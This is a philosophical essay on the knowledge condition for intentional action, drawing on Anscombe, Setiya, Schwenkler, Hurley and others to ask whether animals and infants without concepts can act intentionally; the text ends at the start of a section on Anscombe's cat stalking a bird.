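# What an Agent Must Know to Act Intentionally: Self-Knowledge, Self-Representation or Access to Reasons

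## Intentional action and the requirement that the agent know what she is doing

An intentional action is something a person does on purpose. Putting the kettle on is normally intentional, while sneezing or treading on a snail in the dark is not. One old answer to what makes the difference is that it lies partly in knowledge, since a person does something intentionally only if she knows that she is doing it. The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe gave this answer its modern form in a short book published in 1957, and philosophers have argued over it ever since.

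The requirement that an agent know what she is doing is easier to accept for adult human beings than for anyone else. A dog digging for a bone seems to act on purpose, and so does a one-year-old who pulls a blanket towards her to get the toy lying on it. It is much less clear that the dog knows it is digging or that the child knows she is pulling. Whether they meet the requirement depends largely on what sort of knowledge it involves. On the conceptual reading, the agent needs a conceptual, first-person grasp of what she is doing, roughly the thought "I am digging". On the self-representation reading, she need only represent herself and what she is doing in some way that doesn't require concepts. On the access reading, she needs access to the considerations she acts on, such as that there is a bone in the ground, and need not think about herself at all.

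### The question "Why?"

In *Intention*, Anscombe (1957) identifies intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies. In this sense, a positive answer "gives a reason for acting", as "To make tea" does when someone is asked why she is boiling water. O'Brien takes Anscombe's passage as her starting point in *Actions and questions*.

The question "Why?" has to be restricted to a certain sense because some answers to it give causes rather than reasons for acting. Someone who says "I knocked the cup off the table because I was startled" names a cause of the movement but no reason for making it. Anscombe sees that it would be circular to explain reasons for acting as the kind of reasons that intentional actions have. So she works through the range of answers people give and looks at those that show the question does not apply, such as "I did not know I was doing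 that" or the reply that the movement was involuntary. The question still applies when the answer is "For no particular reason", since a man who doodles for no particular reason is still doodling intentionally.

In *Practical Knowledge and Luminosity*, Piñeros Glasscock retells Anscombe's example of a man who is moving a saw back and forth across a plank. When asked why he is sawing it, he answers that he didn't know he was. The answer is strange, and if we believe it, we no longer think he was sawing the plank intentionally.

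### One event under several descriptions

A person is usually doing many things at once, and she may know about some of them and not others. In *Understanding "Practical Knowledge"*, Schwenkler describes Vashti, who is moving her hand downward, cracking an egg on the side of a bowl, making a soufflé and preparing her daughter's breakfast. If asked why she is moving her hand like that, she says it is to crack the egg. If asked why she is cracking the egg, she mentions the soufflé, and if asked about the soufflé, she mentions breakfast. Each answer gives a further description of what she is doing, and she is acting intentionally under all of these descriptions.

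Suppose, to add to Schwenkler's story, that the crack of the shell wakes a baby in the next flat. Vashti wakes the baby by the same movement that cracks the egg, but if a neighbour asks why she is waking the baby, she will say she had no idea that she was. What she does is intentional under the description "cracking an egg", which she knows applies to it, and unintentional under the description "waking the baby", which she doesn't. This is what philosophers mean by acting intentionally *under a description*, and it is why any knowledge requirement has to specify the description under which the agent must know her action.

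Knowing that one is doing something may not be enough to make it intentional. Anscombe imagines a man who pumps water into the supply of a house, knows that the water will poison the people inside, and says, "I didn't care about that, I was only doing my job of pumping". In her view, that reply is not one of the answers that mark an action as intentional. Kieran Setiya, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), takes the opposite view of a similar case, holding that a paid pumper who carries on after he learns of the poison does poison the household intentionally, though he does not intend or want the harm. This disagreement about foreseen side effects does not affect the requirement of knowledge, because the pumper knows about the poisoning on either view.

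### The knowledge condition

The requirement itself, in the form Setiya gives it, is short:

> If S is intentionally doing A, then S knows that she is doing A.

According to the *knowledge condition*, an agent who is acting intentionally must know what she is doing. She need not know that she will succeed, because a person can be crossing the road even if a car hits her before she reaches the other side. Setiya adds that the knowledge need not involve conscious belief.

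*Knowledge, Practical Knowledge, and Intentional Action* (Shepherd and Carter 2023) lists three versions of the condition. One adds that the agent has her knowledge in virtue of knowing how to do the thing. Another, from Piñeros Glasscock, says that, necessarily, if an agent is doing A "intentionally and under that description", she knows that she is doing A, intentionally and under that description. This secures the match between descriptions that Vashti's case calls for, but unlike the plain version, it also requires the agent to know that she is acting *intentionally*. Piñeros Glasscock thinks the addition is natural, since it would be odd to express one's knowledge by saying "I'm walking, but I'm not sure whether I'm doing it intentionally". An adult can easily meet this extra requirement, but it might be very hard for a dog or an infant, because it seems to take some grasp of what acting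 intentionally is. The plain version is therefore a fairer test of whether such creatures could meet the condition.

It is hard to say how many philosophers accept the condition. According to *Knowing the Good and Knowing What One Is Doing* (2009), most contemporary action theorists accept it or at least find it plausible. Piñeros Glasscock writes that philosophers rejected it almost unanimously for many years before its recent revival. The two accounts may describe different theorists, but either way, nobody can treat the condition as common ground.

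Two other conditions resemble the knowledge requirement. One, the *belief condition on intention*, says that I can intend to do something only if I believe that I am doing it or will do it. It applies to plans for next week as well as present action, and it requires only belief. *Knowing the Good and Knowing What One Is Doing* gives an argument from this condition to the knowledge requirement. If doing A intentionally implies intending to do A, and intending implies belief, then whoever does A intentionally believes that she is doing A. If that belief is justified and not true merely by luck, it will normally amount to knowledge. Each step is open to challenge. Setiya's pumper, for example, poisons people intentionally without intending to. And a forgetful man may intend to post his bills on the way to work while doubting that he will, which counts against the belief condition but not against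 a claim about what he knows once he is standing at the postbox.

The other related condition is the *knowledge condition on moral responsibility*, which concerns what a person must know, or ought to have known, before it is fair to blame her. Piñeros Glasscock notes that Aristotle listed cognitive conditions of this kind for voluntary action. But whether someone is to blame is a different question from whether she acted intentionally. A driver who knocks down a cyclist without checking her mirror does not do so intentionally, but we may well blame her because she should have looked. A small child may pull the cat's tail intentionally and be too young for blame. So the fact that nobody holds animals and infants to account is not a reason to deny that they act intentionally.

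### Knowing without looking

Anscombe holds that an agent knows her intentional actions *without observation*. As she puts it, I can say what I am doing without looking to see. Her first illustration is the knowledge people have of some of their own bodily movements. Setiya reads the phrase as also excluding inference. On this reading, Vashti doesn't infer from seeing a broken shell that she must be cracking an egg.

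A person can also know of an unintentional movement without observing it. Anscombe's example is the muscle jerk that sometimes comes as one drops off to sleep. Setiya reports that Anscombe concedes a supporting role to perception, since Vashti could hardly make a soufflé with her eyes shut. But the claim is that Vashti's knowledge of what she is doing goes beyond anything that observation or prior evidence could support. Paul Grice, the Oxford philosopher of language, rejected this claim. He held that we infer what we are doing from our knowledge of our own will and abilities.

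Anscombe's second name for this knowledge is "practical knowledge", which she links to Aquinas's formula that such knowledge is the cause of what it understands. Philosophers disagree about whether the two names pick out the same feature. *Anscombe and Wittgenstein on Knowledge 'without Observation'* treats them as two descriptions of one thing, whereas Schwenkler argues that the practical character is more important and that an agent's practical knowledge may sometimes rest on perception.

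The phrase "without observation" settles very little about the dog and the infant, because it rules out one source of the agent's knowledge without specifying what form that knowledge takes. A dog can presumably keep track of its digging without watching its paws, just as Vashti can keep track of what she is doing without watching herself.

### Concepts, and representing things without them

Whether the dog could have such knowledge depends partly on what concepts are. Many philosophers take them to be the constituents of thoughts, so that someone who believes the kettle is hot must have the concepts of a kettle and of being hot. In 1982, the philosopher Gareth Evans proposed a test, the *generality constraint*. He argued that thinking that *a* is *F* involves two separable capacities. One is the capacity to think of *a*, which one could also use to think that *a* is *G*. The other is a grasp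 of what it is to be *F*, which one could also apply to *b*. So anyone who can think that *a* is *F* and that *b* is *G* can also think that *a* is *G* and that *b* is *F*. For example, if I can think that the bowl is chipped and that the jug is heavy, I can also think that the bowl is heavy and that the jug is chipped. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science calls this ability "free recombinability".

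The constraint is demanding when applied to knowledge of one's own actions. For a dog to satisfy it in thinking "I am digging", the dog must be able to think of itself in the same way as sleeping or wet, if it has those concepts, and to apply its concept of digging to another dog. Hurley, in *Making sense of animals*, doubts that we can assume animals can do this. She argues that an animal may use information about itself intelligently as it moves around and still be unable to generalise from itself to others, or to use the information outside the context and need that called for it.

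A creature that fails the test can still have a view of the world. *Non-conceptual content* is content that a creature can represent without having the concepts needed to state it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nonconceptual Mental Content* (2003) illustrates the idea with an experiment by Renée Baillargeon. She let infants watch a screen swing through 180 degrees until they lost interest. When the screen then appeared to swing through an object behind it, their interest revived, as though they had expected the object to stop it. The infants apparently represent a solid thing that persists out of sight. Yet on one influential view, this capacity belongs to a specialised system for tracking objects, and the infants cannot use it to think about other matters. If so, the capacity fails the generality constraint, and the content is non-conceptual.

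That verdict depends on a strict view of concepts. Elizabeth Spelke, a developmental psychologist, credits infants with an early concept of an object on similar evidence. If having the concept of a bone requires only telling bones from other things and treating them suitably, the dog already has it.

### Non-conceptual agents and non-rational agents

Non-conceptual and non-rational agents are easily confused, but they lack different abilities. A *non-conceptual agent* has representations that work only in particular contexts and so fail the generality constraint. A *non-rational agent* cannot assess considerations as reasons, whether or not it can respond to them. A dog that digs where it smells a bone is responding to a consideration. To assess it, the dog would have to ask something like whether the smell is a good enough reason to dig up the lawn.

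We can easily imagine an agent who has concepts but does not assess her reasons, such as a young child who talks fluently about dogs and bones and recombines her thoughts freely, but has never asked whether something was a good reason for what she did. An agent who assesses her reasons but lacks concepts is harder to imagine. Weighing a consideration seems to involve separating it from how strongly it moves her now and comparing it with others, and this seems to be the same freedom from context that a non-conceptual agent lacks. Some philosophers would deny that an agent can have either capacity without the other. On John McDowell's view, having a concept involves being able to justify judgments that use it, so having concepts is already tied to giving reasons.

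Hurley's position depends on the distinction, though she uses different terms. She places intentional agency between fixed responses to stimuli and full conceptual ability. Conditioned responses fall below this middle ground. If an experimenter arranges that approaching the feeding place *prevents* the food from arriving, an animal whose approach is a conditioned response will keep approaching. An intentional agent can combine one end with different means, make a mistake, and try another way. Hurley argues that such an agent has its own reasons, on what she calls "islands of practical rationality", although it lacks context-free concepts. An agent she calls rational, within limits, may therefore well be non-rational in the sense just defined, because it responds to reasons but cannot step back and assess them.

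### Three claims that cannot all be true

With these terms in place, the difficulty over the dog and the infant comes down to a conflict between three claims, each of which has something going for it:

1. Whoever does something intentionally knows what she is doing.
2. Knowing what one is doing requires concepts.
3. Some creatures without concepts act intentionally.

The third claim describes creatures that act intentionally but lack concepts. By the first claim, such a creature knows what it is doing, and by the second it therefore has concepts, which contradicts the description. Any two of the claims rule out the remaining one. The triad is only a way to organize a scattered debate, not an argument that Anscombe, Hurley or anyone else has published.

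The example of the man with the saw supports the first claim. The behaviour of animals and infants supports the third, as do arguments like Hurley's. The argument for the second is that knowing one is doing A involves, on most accounts, believing it, and belief is the standard example of a state whose content we may specify only with concepts the believer has. So an agent who knows that she is digging must have a concept of digging and some way of thinking of herself.

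The conceptual reading accepts that chain and gives up the third claim. This need not mean treating animals as machines. Setiya contrasts acting for a reason with the "mere purposive behavior" of other animals, and Jennifer Hornsby, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* (1998), leaves room for conscious creatures that do things, and perhaps experience doing them, without being rational agents who do things intentionally. A defender could also reinterpret the third claim and allow that animals act intentionally in some other sense. Anscombe discusses intention in animals in *Intention*, so it would be rash to count her among those who simply deny that they have it. The easiest way to avoid the conflict is to weaken the notion of a concept until dogs and infants have plenty of them. The third claim then loses its examples, so the claims no longer conflict in practice, but "conceptual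 knowledge" also comes to mean rather little.

On the self-representation reading, the second claim is the false one. An agent can keep track of what she is doing in a non-conceptual way, much as Baillargeon's infants keep track of the hidden object, and acting intentionally requires no more knowledge than that. The weak point of this reading is that it calls such tracking knowledge. If knowledge entails belief, and belief requires concepts, then a defender of the reading has to explain why a state that falls short of belief counts as knowledge.

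The access reading reinterprets the first claim. A person who answers Anscombe's question accepts that she is doing the thing and gives a reason for it. The access reading starts from the reason, while the other two readings start from the acceptance. On this view, the dog needs the presence of the bone to be available to it as a reason for digging. It does not need knowledge about itself, so the second claim, even if true, no longer rules out its digging intentionally. This reading may be a replacement for the knowledge condition rather than a version of it, and it leaves open whether access to a reason also requires concepts.

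Shepherd and Carter give a fourth response, which is to drop the first claim. Schwenkler too allows that a person can do something intentionally without knowing that she is doing it. The most famous example is Donald Davidson's man who presses hard on his pen to make ten carbon copies and cannot tell whether he is succeeding. The matter is far from settled, because Beddor and Pavese, in *Practical Knowledge without Luminosity*, defend a version of the knowledge condition against Piñeros Glasscock's argument that it leads to contradiction.

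Even if the counterexamples succeed, they may give less support than one would expect to the view that a dog can act intentionally. Davidson's copier has every concept he needs and knows that he is writing. Davidson therefore kept a weaker requirement, that the agent know what he does under *some* description. Hornsby keeps a similar one, that a person who acts intentionally knows at least what she is trying to do. If either requirement replaces the first claim, and the second claim is read as covering knowledge of what one is trying to do, the conflict returns, because a creature without concepts would have no such knowledge under any description. Defending the view about the dog in this way means rejecting the weaker requirements too, and the copier example gives us no reason to do that.

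## Knowledge as conceptual self-knowledge

The conceptual reading takes the knowledge condition at its word. If a woman is digging a hole intentionally, she knows that she is digging in much the same way as she knows other facts she could tell us about. She has a thought that consists of concepts, and in this case the thought is about herself. The argument for the reading has four premises, which philosophers often defend separately:

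1. An action is intentional only under certain descriptions.
2. The agent's own knowledge of what she is doing determines which descriptions these are.
3. To know her action under a description, the agent must grasp the concepts in the description and be able to give it in answer to the question "Why?"
4. This knowledge is first-personal, so the agent must be able to think of herself as "I".

If all four premises are true, anyone who acts intentionally has a conceptual, first-person grasp of what they are doing. The premise that actions are intentional only under certain descriptions is the least controversial, and the other three need defending.

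### From descriptions to concepts

Frey (2017), in *Action, Knowledge, and Human Goodness*, defends the second premise with the example of Jones, who flips a light switch and so lights the room and wakes the dog. We can tell which of these things he is doing intentionally from what he knows and how it connects with his reasons, not from looking harder at the movement. If he had no idea the dog was there, he can't have had a reason for waking it.

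Frey adds that the agent's knowledge leaves a good deal unspecified. Jones is walking up Fifth Avenue to buy milk. He may take 780 steps and pick the third carton from the left, but he does neither intentionally, because he hasn't counted his steps and any carton would have done.

What an agent has in mind can also affect what they do intentionally when the outward act stays the same. Newstead (2009), in *Interpreting Anscombe's Intention §32ff*, illustrates this with the reasoning popularly attributed to Harry Truman, that dropping an atomic bomb would force Japan to surrender and so end the war quickly. If Truman had ordered the bombing without reasoning this way, he would not have been intentionally acting to end the war quickly.

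However, Frey points out that someone who knocks a cup off the table because he is startled knows what he did, and knows why without having to observe anything, but did not do it intentionally. So the premise that the agent's knowledge determines the intentional descriptions is true only of knowledge that connects with her reasons for acting. Anscombe's account of practical knowledge is meant to explain this connection.

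If the agent does have such knowledge, one reason to think the knowledge requires concepts is that knowing involves believing, and beliefs have conceptual content. But Campbell, in *An Epistemology for Practical Knowledge*, suggests that practical knowledge involves intention in the way that ordinary empirical knowledge involves belief. If that is right, the argument from belief no longer applies, and a defender of the conceptual reading has to show that intentions require concepts too.

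A more direct argument starts from the question "Why?" An agent who answers it accepts its description of her action, and she can't accept a description she doesn't understand. Someone who has never heard of a soufflé might follow Vashti's instructions one line at a time. She would separate the eggs and beat the whites intentionally, but it would be odd to say that she was intentionally making a soufflé, even if one came out of the oven.

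An agent need not be able to talk to be able to answer the question "Why?". Wiseman, in *What am I and What am I doing?*, attributes to Anscombe the view that concepts are capacities, and that besides using the word "intention", we exercise the concept when we act, when we reason about what to do, and when somebody else's behaviour makes sense to us or fails to. A man who loses his speech after a stroke may still be able to exercise it in these other ways. Wiseman describes practical knowledge as the exercise of a "capacity to say" what one is doing, but she stresses that the exchange of "Why?" and "Because" is not merely a linguistic skill, like knowing the alphabet.

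The step from descriptions to concepts is still the easiest one to resist. We need concepts to describe what an agent is doing, but it doesn't follow that she needs them to do it. Newstead, defending Anscombe, doubts that the agent's awareness has to be conceptual or propositional. She borrows an example from Johannes Roessler, in which someone works out how to get a table through a door by picturing it at various angles. The person ends up knowing how she is going to tilt the table, though she may have no concept of that exact angle. A defender of the conceptual reading can reply that the person does have the concepts of a table and a door, and can think of the angle as "like this". This reply seems fair, but it works only because she is an adult with plenty of concepts to draw on. Neither the example nor the reply shows whether an agent's awareness of what she is doing could be non-conceptual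 throughout.

Ordinary cases give a good deal of support to the claim that an agent's knowledge of their own actions is first-personal. Marcus, in *Practical Knowledge as Knowledge of a Normative Judgment*, describes a man who sees someone in a mirror tracking mud into a restaurant and then realizes that he is looking at himself. Before he realizes this, he knows that the person he sees is tracking in mud, and that person is in fact him, but this isn't the sort of knowledge an agent has. Marcus contrasts this case with an example from Matthias Haase. If I know that the spatula is in the drawer because I put it there, I don't remember *somebody* putting it there and then work out that it must have been me.

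### The cause of what it understands

Anscombe says that practical knowledge is "the cause of what it understands", whereas speculative knowledge is "derived from the objects known". Speculative knowledge is the ordinary kind, which has to fit existing facts. I know the egg has cracked because it has cracked, and my knowing makes no difference to the egg. In her view, modern philosophers recognize only this kind of knowledge, so when they ask how an agent knows what she is doing, they look for a strange inner eye that watches her act.

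It is hard to see how knowing that something is happening could cause it to happen. The philosopher David Velleman complained that Anscombe's conception looked "not just causally perverse but epistemically mysterious", though Schwenkler notes that he later softened this view. Much depends on what "cause" means. In Aristotle's terminology, an *efficient cause* brings something about, as the blow of an axe brings down a tree. A *formal cause* makes something the kind of thing it is, as the shape of a statue makes the bronze a statue rather than a lump. We can compare the two interpretations by applying them to Vashti, who is cracking an egg to make a soufflé for her daughter's breakfast.

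On the efficient-cause interpretation, a thought in Vashti's mind sets her hand moving. Schwenkler models this interpretation on Thomas Hobbes's view that walking, speaking and other voluntary movements begin with a thought of where to go or what to do. If Vashti had been thinking of toast, her hand would have gone to the bread. This explains how her thinking affects what happens, but it is less clear what it has to do with *knowledge*, since the thought comes before there is any movement to know about.

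Newstead considers two attempts to explain the agent's knowledge within a causal theory of this kind. Hanna Pickard proposes that we know what we are doing through body sense, the feeling we have of our own limbs from the inside. Newstead objects that these signals take about 20 to 50 milliseconds to reach the brain, whereas a teacher who has planned what to write on the board knows what she is going to write before she starts. Christopher Peacocke proposes that because our intentions normally lead to the movements we intend, we are entitled to assume that we are making those movements unless we have reason to doubt it, as someone who had recently been paralysed would. Newstead prefers this proposal but thinks it explains only our knowledge of what we are doing now. She also objects more generally that causal theories treat an agent's knowledge as practical only because it is *about* action,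 whereas Anscombe thought it was a different kind of knowledge.

On the formal-cause interpretation, Vashti's knowledge makes what she is doing a case of making a soufflé. Schwenkler asks us to imagine all her movements without that knowledge. They would not determine whether she was making a soufflé or an omelette, or whether it was for breakfast or lunch. Her hand would still come down and the shell would still crack, but nothing would make the first a means to the second. Anscombe compares actions with writing. Chalk marks on a blackboard make up a word only because they mean something, and a series of movements makes up an action only because someone has a purpose in making them. A bag of apples, by contrast, would be a single thing even if nobody had ever asked what it weighed.

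This interpretation supports two of the four premises. If the agent's understanding arranges her movements into means and ends, that would explain why her knowledge determines the descriptions under which her action is intentional. And if Vashti has to know that she is cracking the egg *because* she is making a soufflé, she has to relate one description of her action to another, which seems to require concepts.

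On its own, however, the formal-cause interpretation could leave an agent's knowledge with no role in guiding the action. Wittgenstein imagined leaves that say "Now I'll go this way" and "Now I'll go that way" as the wind blows them about. The leaves might think of their movements as a purposeful journey, but the wind would still determine where they went. So Schwenkler argues that practical knowledge must also guide what the agent does. He draws on Thomas Aquinas, who held that God can know the world without receiving anything from it because he knows it as its maker.

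According to Aquinas, knowledge can be practical because it concerns something the knower can produce, because it considers how to produce it, or because its purpose is to produce it. A builder who works out how one might build a certain house, merely out of curiosity, has knowledge that is practical in its object and method but not in its purpose. Schwenkler thinks that two of these features, the agent's power and her purpose, are essential to an agent's knowledge of what she is doing:

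- **Power.** The leaves can't affect where they are going. Similarly, Vashti knows that the thing in her hand is an egg, and she couldn't crack an egg intentionally without knowing this, but she has no power to make it an egg. So her knowledge that it is an egg is speculative.
- **Purpose.** If someone pushes me down a bank and I happily let myself slide, I know that I am sliding and may be able to stop. But my knowledge doesn't have the purpose of making me slide, so it isn't practical either.

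Anscombe's example of a man with a shopping list shows what it is for knowledge to have such a purpose. A detective follows the man and writes down everything he buys, so the two lists might contain the same words. If the shopper's list says butter and he has bought margarine, the mistake is in what he did, and he should take the margarine back. If the detective's list says butter, the mistake is in the list, and he should cross out the word. Schwenkler applies the same idea to the man who pumps poisoned water into a house. Suppose we tell him that the poison is old and won't work. If he was poisoning the household intentionally, we would expect him to be annoyed or to look for a stronger poison. If he was only doing his job, he has no reason to do anything about it.

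On this account, practical knowledge is a cause in both senses, since it makes the action what it is and also guides it. The chapter *Practical Knowledge*, on the closing sections of *Intention*, argues that Anscombe meant both. An earlier paper, *Perception and Practical Knowledge* (Schwenkler, 2011), used the idea of guidance to reinterpret her phrase "without observation". Anscombe describes opening a window and, in doing so, casting a spot of light on the wall. Schwenkler thinks that she may well rely on her eyes to know that she is doing each of these things, but that her knowledge that she is opening the window is different because it helps her to open it.

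Combining the two kinds of cause answers the worry about the leaves, but it doesn't support the argument that agents need concepts. To guide her action, an agent must register how it is going and correct it when it goes wrong, and this doesn't obviously require concepts. That requirement comes from the other half of the account, on which the agent understands her movements as means to an end. Someone who doubts the conceptual reading could therefore accept everything Schwenkler says about guidance and still deny that the guiding state has to be a thought. Schwenkler allows that this state may sometimes fall short of knowledge.

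### Why intentional action should involve knowledge at all

Even if practical knowledge works as Schwenkler describes, we might ask why an agent must have it. Frey, Marcus and Velleman give quite different answers.

Frey holds that knowing what one is doing is the same as knowing what is good about doing it. Many philosophers have held that we do things intentionally only if we see some good in them. People often accept either this claim or the knowledge condition without the other. According to Frey, Setiya and Velleman accept the knowledge condition but reject the claim about goodness, while Davidson does the reverse. She argues that in Anscombe's theory one must accept both claims or neither.

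Frey argues from the *practical syllogism*, which sets out an agent's reasons as premises and her action as the conclusion. For example, Jones wants milk, the shop up the road sells it, and so he walks up the road. The premises show what good he thinks the walk will do. Frey holds that this order of means and ends makes the walk the action that it is. So if Jones knows what he is doing, he knows this order, and therefore knows the supposed good of what he is doing.

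The word "supposed" allows for agents who are wrong about what is good. A harder case is an agent who sees nothing good in what he is doing. Suppose Jones wakes the dog out of spite and despises himself for it. He knows what he is doing, but it is hard to say what good he sees in it. Frey could reply that he sees waking the dog as a way of getting his own back. But if that is enough, "good" seems to mean little more than "something he is after", and knowing the good of an action adds very little to knowing its purpose.

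Marcus goes further than Frey and holds that an action *is* a judgment about what to do. He calls this view *Normativism* and takes it from a reading of Aristotle's claim that action is the conclusion of practical reasoning. On a more common view, when I type a sentence, my reasons lead me to form an intention, which then causes my finger to move. Marcus objects that this leaves a gap between my reasons and my action, because my reasons support only the intention, yet I take myself to have a reason for moving my finger in just that way. Normativism also closes a second gap, between what I know in acting and the action. I can normally know what I have judged to be the thing to do without observing anything, so if my action is that judgment, I can know my action in the same way.

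If Marcus is right that actions are judgments, defenders of the conceptual reading hardly need their other arguments, because judgments are the clearest examples of conceptual thought. But this view faces serious objections, several of which Marcus lists himself. Weak-willed people do what they judge they should not, and a person can judge that swimming to the moon is the thing to do without doing it. He also mentions the complaint that such views open too wide a gap between human adults and animals or children who can't yet speak.

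Marcus discusses at more length the objection that knowledge of action depends on perception. In his example, he is building a penguin out of Lego when his sister phones and asks what he is doing. He can tell her without looking at the penguin, but he couldn't build it without looking at the colours and listening for the click of the bricks. Marcus replies that looking is part of *building* the penguin, and it doesn't follow that he knows *by* looking that he is building it. If his sister asks whether he is *actually* building it, meaning whether it is going to work, he does have to look. But he thinks this is a different question, which an onlooker could answer equally well.

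It isn't clear that we can separate the two questions so neatly. Schwenkler points out that someone who means to paint a wall yellow but is using white paint by mistake is not painting it yellow, only trying to. If Marcus has opened the wrong box and its bricks could never make a penguin, he doesn't seem to be building a penguin either. His answer to his sister then depends on how things are in the world as well as on what he has judged he should do. Marcus can say that a bad enough plan makes both the intention and the action defective, and that a good plan includes checking. That would explain why people who act well are usually right about what they are doing, but it also gives perception a larger part in securing their knowledge than it seemed to have under Normativism.

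The other main objection Marcus considers comes from Haase. If I am in the middle of building a penguin, I must already have built some of it, and I know that I have. But to know that I have built the feet is not to judge that anything is *to be done*. Marcus replies that memory can preserve how we know something as well as what we know. If I saw this morning that the house on the corner was purple, I still know it by having seen it. In the same way, he thinks, I know that I built the feet by having built them. I once judged that building them was to be done, and I now remember it as what *was* to be done.

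Velleman, unlike Frey and Marcus, explains the agent's knowledge by something she wants. In *Practical Reflection* (1989), he imagines you walking up Fifth Avenue and suddenly forgetting why. You stop until you remember. Velleman thinks you stop because, like everyone else, you want to know what you are doing, and this desire has been helping to keep you going. The desire also gives you a reason to do what you expect yourself to do. Once you expect to walk to the shop, you will understand what you are doing if you walk there, so you have an extra motive to do it, and the expectation comes true. This account uses efficient causation to explain how knowledge can bring about what is known, and it removes much of the mystery. It also makes self-knowledge an *aim* of action, which an agent can fail to achieve. For Frey and Marcus, an agent who doesn't know what she is doing isn't doing it intentionally.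 If self-knowledge is an aim, we might say instead that she is acting less successfully than she could.

One might doubt that everyone who acts intentionally has this desire. A man who no longer cared whether he understood his own behaviour could still go out for milk when he ran out, and he would seem to do so as intentionally as ever. Velleman could say that the desire is still at work in the background, as the desire to avoid pain is when we aren't thinking about it. But then we would need some evidence for it besides the fact that people generally know what they are doing. Either way, his view requires at least as much of an agent as the four premises do, since wanting to know what one is doing seems to require an idea of oneself and of one's actions.

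### Does the agent have to think of herself as "I"?

All of this takes for granted that the agent's knowledge is about *her*. Naturally understood, when Vashti thinks "I am cracking an egg", the word "I" refers to Vashti and the rest of the thought describes her. In her 1975 paper "The First Person", Anscombe denied that "I" refers to anything. Most philosophers have found this incredible, including many who admire *Intention*. Wiseman argues that they can't accept *Intention* while rejecting this view, because Anscombe's account of practical knowledge depends on it.

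Anscombe imagines a society in which everyone has two names. One is a letter from "B" to "Z", marked on the person's chest and back, where other people can see it but she can't. The other is "A", stamped on the inside of every wrist. People use the letters to report what others are doing and "A" to report what they are doing themselves. If B says "A is fetching water", her statement is true if B is fetching water. So "A" seems to work just like our word "I", but Wiseman points out that these people have to *observe* what they are doing before they can report it. In her view, they therefore have no practical knowledge, and their society lacks the concept of intention.

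Wiseman contrasts them with someone who is on her way to the library to vote. She believes, correctly, that it is Thursday and that one can vote at the library on Thursdays. She can say "I am casting my vote" because she knows how to go about voting and is now doing so. She does not pick out a person and then report what that person is doing. An onlooker who says that she is casting her vote describes the same event, but has to pick her out and find out who is doing it.

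If Wiseman is right, an agent does not have to represent herself, in the sense of having herself in mind as an object and attributing an action to it. The conceptual reading could survive this with a small change to its premise about first-person thought. The agent would have to be able to use "I", but she would not refer to herself by using it. She would still have to understand what it is to cast a vote. Wiseman also insists that "I" is not an empty grammatical marker on this view, since using it draws on a complex set of abilities. This change would, however, complicate the use of Evans's generality constraint, which applies to thoughts that combine an idea of an object with an idea of what it is like. On Anscombe's view, "I am digging" isn't a thought of that kind. We could still ask whether a creature can think of others as digging, but not whether it can think of itself in the same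 way.

Practical knowledge may not depend on denying that "I" refers. The imagined society shows that "I" is not a name we apply to ourselves by looking, but it doesn't show that no referring word could play the role of "I". In *Rational Agency without Self-Knowledge*, Roelofs defines the concept of "I" as one that refers to whoever produced the thought or utterance it occurs in. A speaker who follows this rule doesn't need to look at anything and can't pick out the wrong person. Wiseman acknowledges that names are only one way of referring to things, but she thinks the objection misses the purpose of the example, which is to show how different "I" is from words we use to pick things out. We can accept this difference and still say that "I" refers by a rule, in which case the agent would represent herself, though without effort.

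Roelofs doubts the premise for a different reason. He argues that agents could do without the concept of "I" and use only "we". His example is a future couple, Alfie and Bettie, who want a closer union than marriage allows and get implants that link their brains. Each can then move the other's body as directly as his or her own. If Bettie decides to take off a pair of burning trousers and Alfie is the one wearing them, Alfie's hands take them off. Neither keeps track of which of them is which, and they think of everything they do as something "we" are doing.

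If we ask Alfie why he, in particular, is taking off the trousers, he might say that he didn't know it was he, and not Bettie, who was doing it. By Anscombe's test, this suggests that he wasn't doing it intentionally. But he might add that, whichever of them was doing it, they were doing it because the trousers were on fire. He knows the reason, so his answer no longer suggests an accident. If the two of them had said "We didn't know we were doing that", the question would have had no application. So Roelofs concludes that knowledge of what *we* are doing can separate intentional from unintentional actions just as well as knowledge of what *I* am doing.

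One objection is that anybody who thinks of a group as "we" must already think of it as including herself. Roelofs replies that a child could learn to use "we" from doing things with others, without first learning to use "I". A more serious objection comes from Carol Rovane's view of what makes someone a single agent. If Alfie and Bettie share so much of their thinking, we might say that they have become one agent with two bodies. Their "we" would then be that agent's word for "I", and the example would not challenge the original premise. Roelofs answers that a group can be an agent without its members ceasing to be agents too. Unless we accept this, his example shows only that an agent might be spread over more than one body.

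Even if Roelofs is right, he removes only the requirement that the agent have *singular* self-knowledge. Alfie and Bettie still have a first-person concept and understand what it is to take off a pair of trousers. Roelofs also leaves open whether agents need a more basic, pre-conceptual way of representing themselves as individuals.

### Agents without concepts

On the conceptual reading, what a person can do intentionally depends on which concepts she has. Suppose Vashti is making a soufflé, and her three-year-old daughter, wanting to help, hits an egg against the bowl. The daughter can hit the egg intentionally if she has the concepts of hitting and of an egg. But if she has no idea what a soufflé is, she is not intentionally making one, even though Vashti is when she hits the next egg in the same way.

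A much younger child might have no concepts at all. She may control her hands well and clearly be after the toy when she pulls at the blanket. But she doesn't grasp any description of what she is doing, so she can't know it under any description. Neither Wiseman's view of "I" nor Roelofs's use of "we" would change this, because the child would still not understand what it is to pull something. If the argument is sound, no agent without concepts ever acts intentionally.

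## Animal intention on the conceptual reading

Most of the ideas in this argument come from Anscombe, but she didn't accept its conclusion. Early in *Intention* she writes that animals can have intentions "though lacking any distinct expression of intention", and towards the end she gives the example of a cat stalking a bird. Her remarks on animals are short, and philosophers who accept most of her theory still disagree about how these remarks fit into it.

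### The cat, the bird and the bird-lime

A cat crouches and slinks along with its eye fixed on a bird. If someone asks why it is moving like that, we answer that it is stalking the bird. Anscombe thinks we then describe the cat just as we describe people who act with intentions, because we say what further thing it is doing *in* doing something. We do this even though, she adds, the cat "cannot give expression to any knowledge of its own action". Yet soon afterwards she writes that an agent carries out an intention under certain descriptions, and that "the agent's knowledge of what he is doing" supplies those descriptions.

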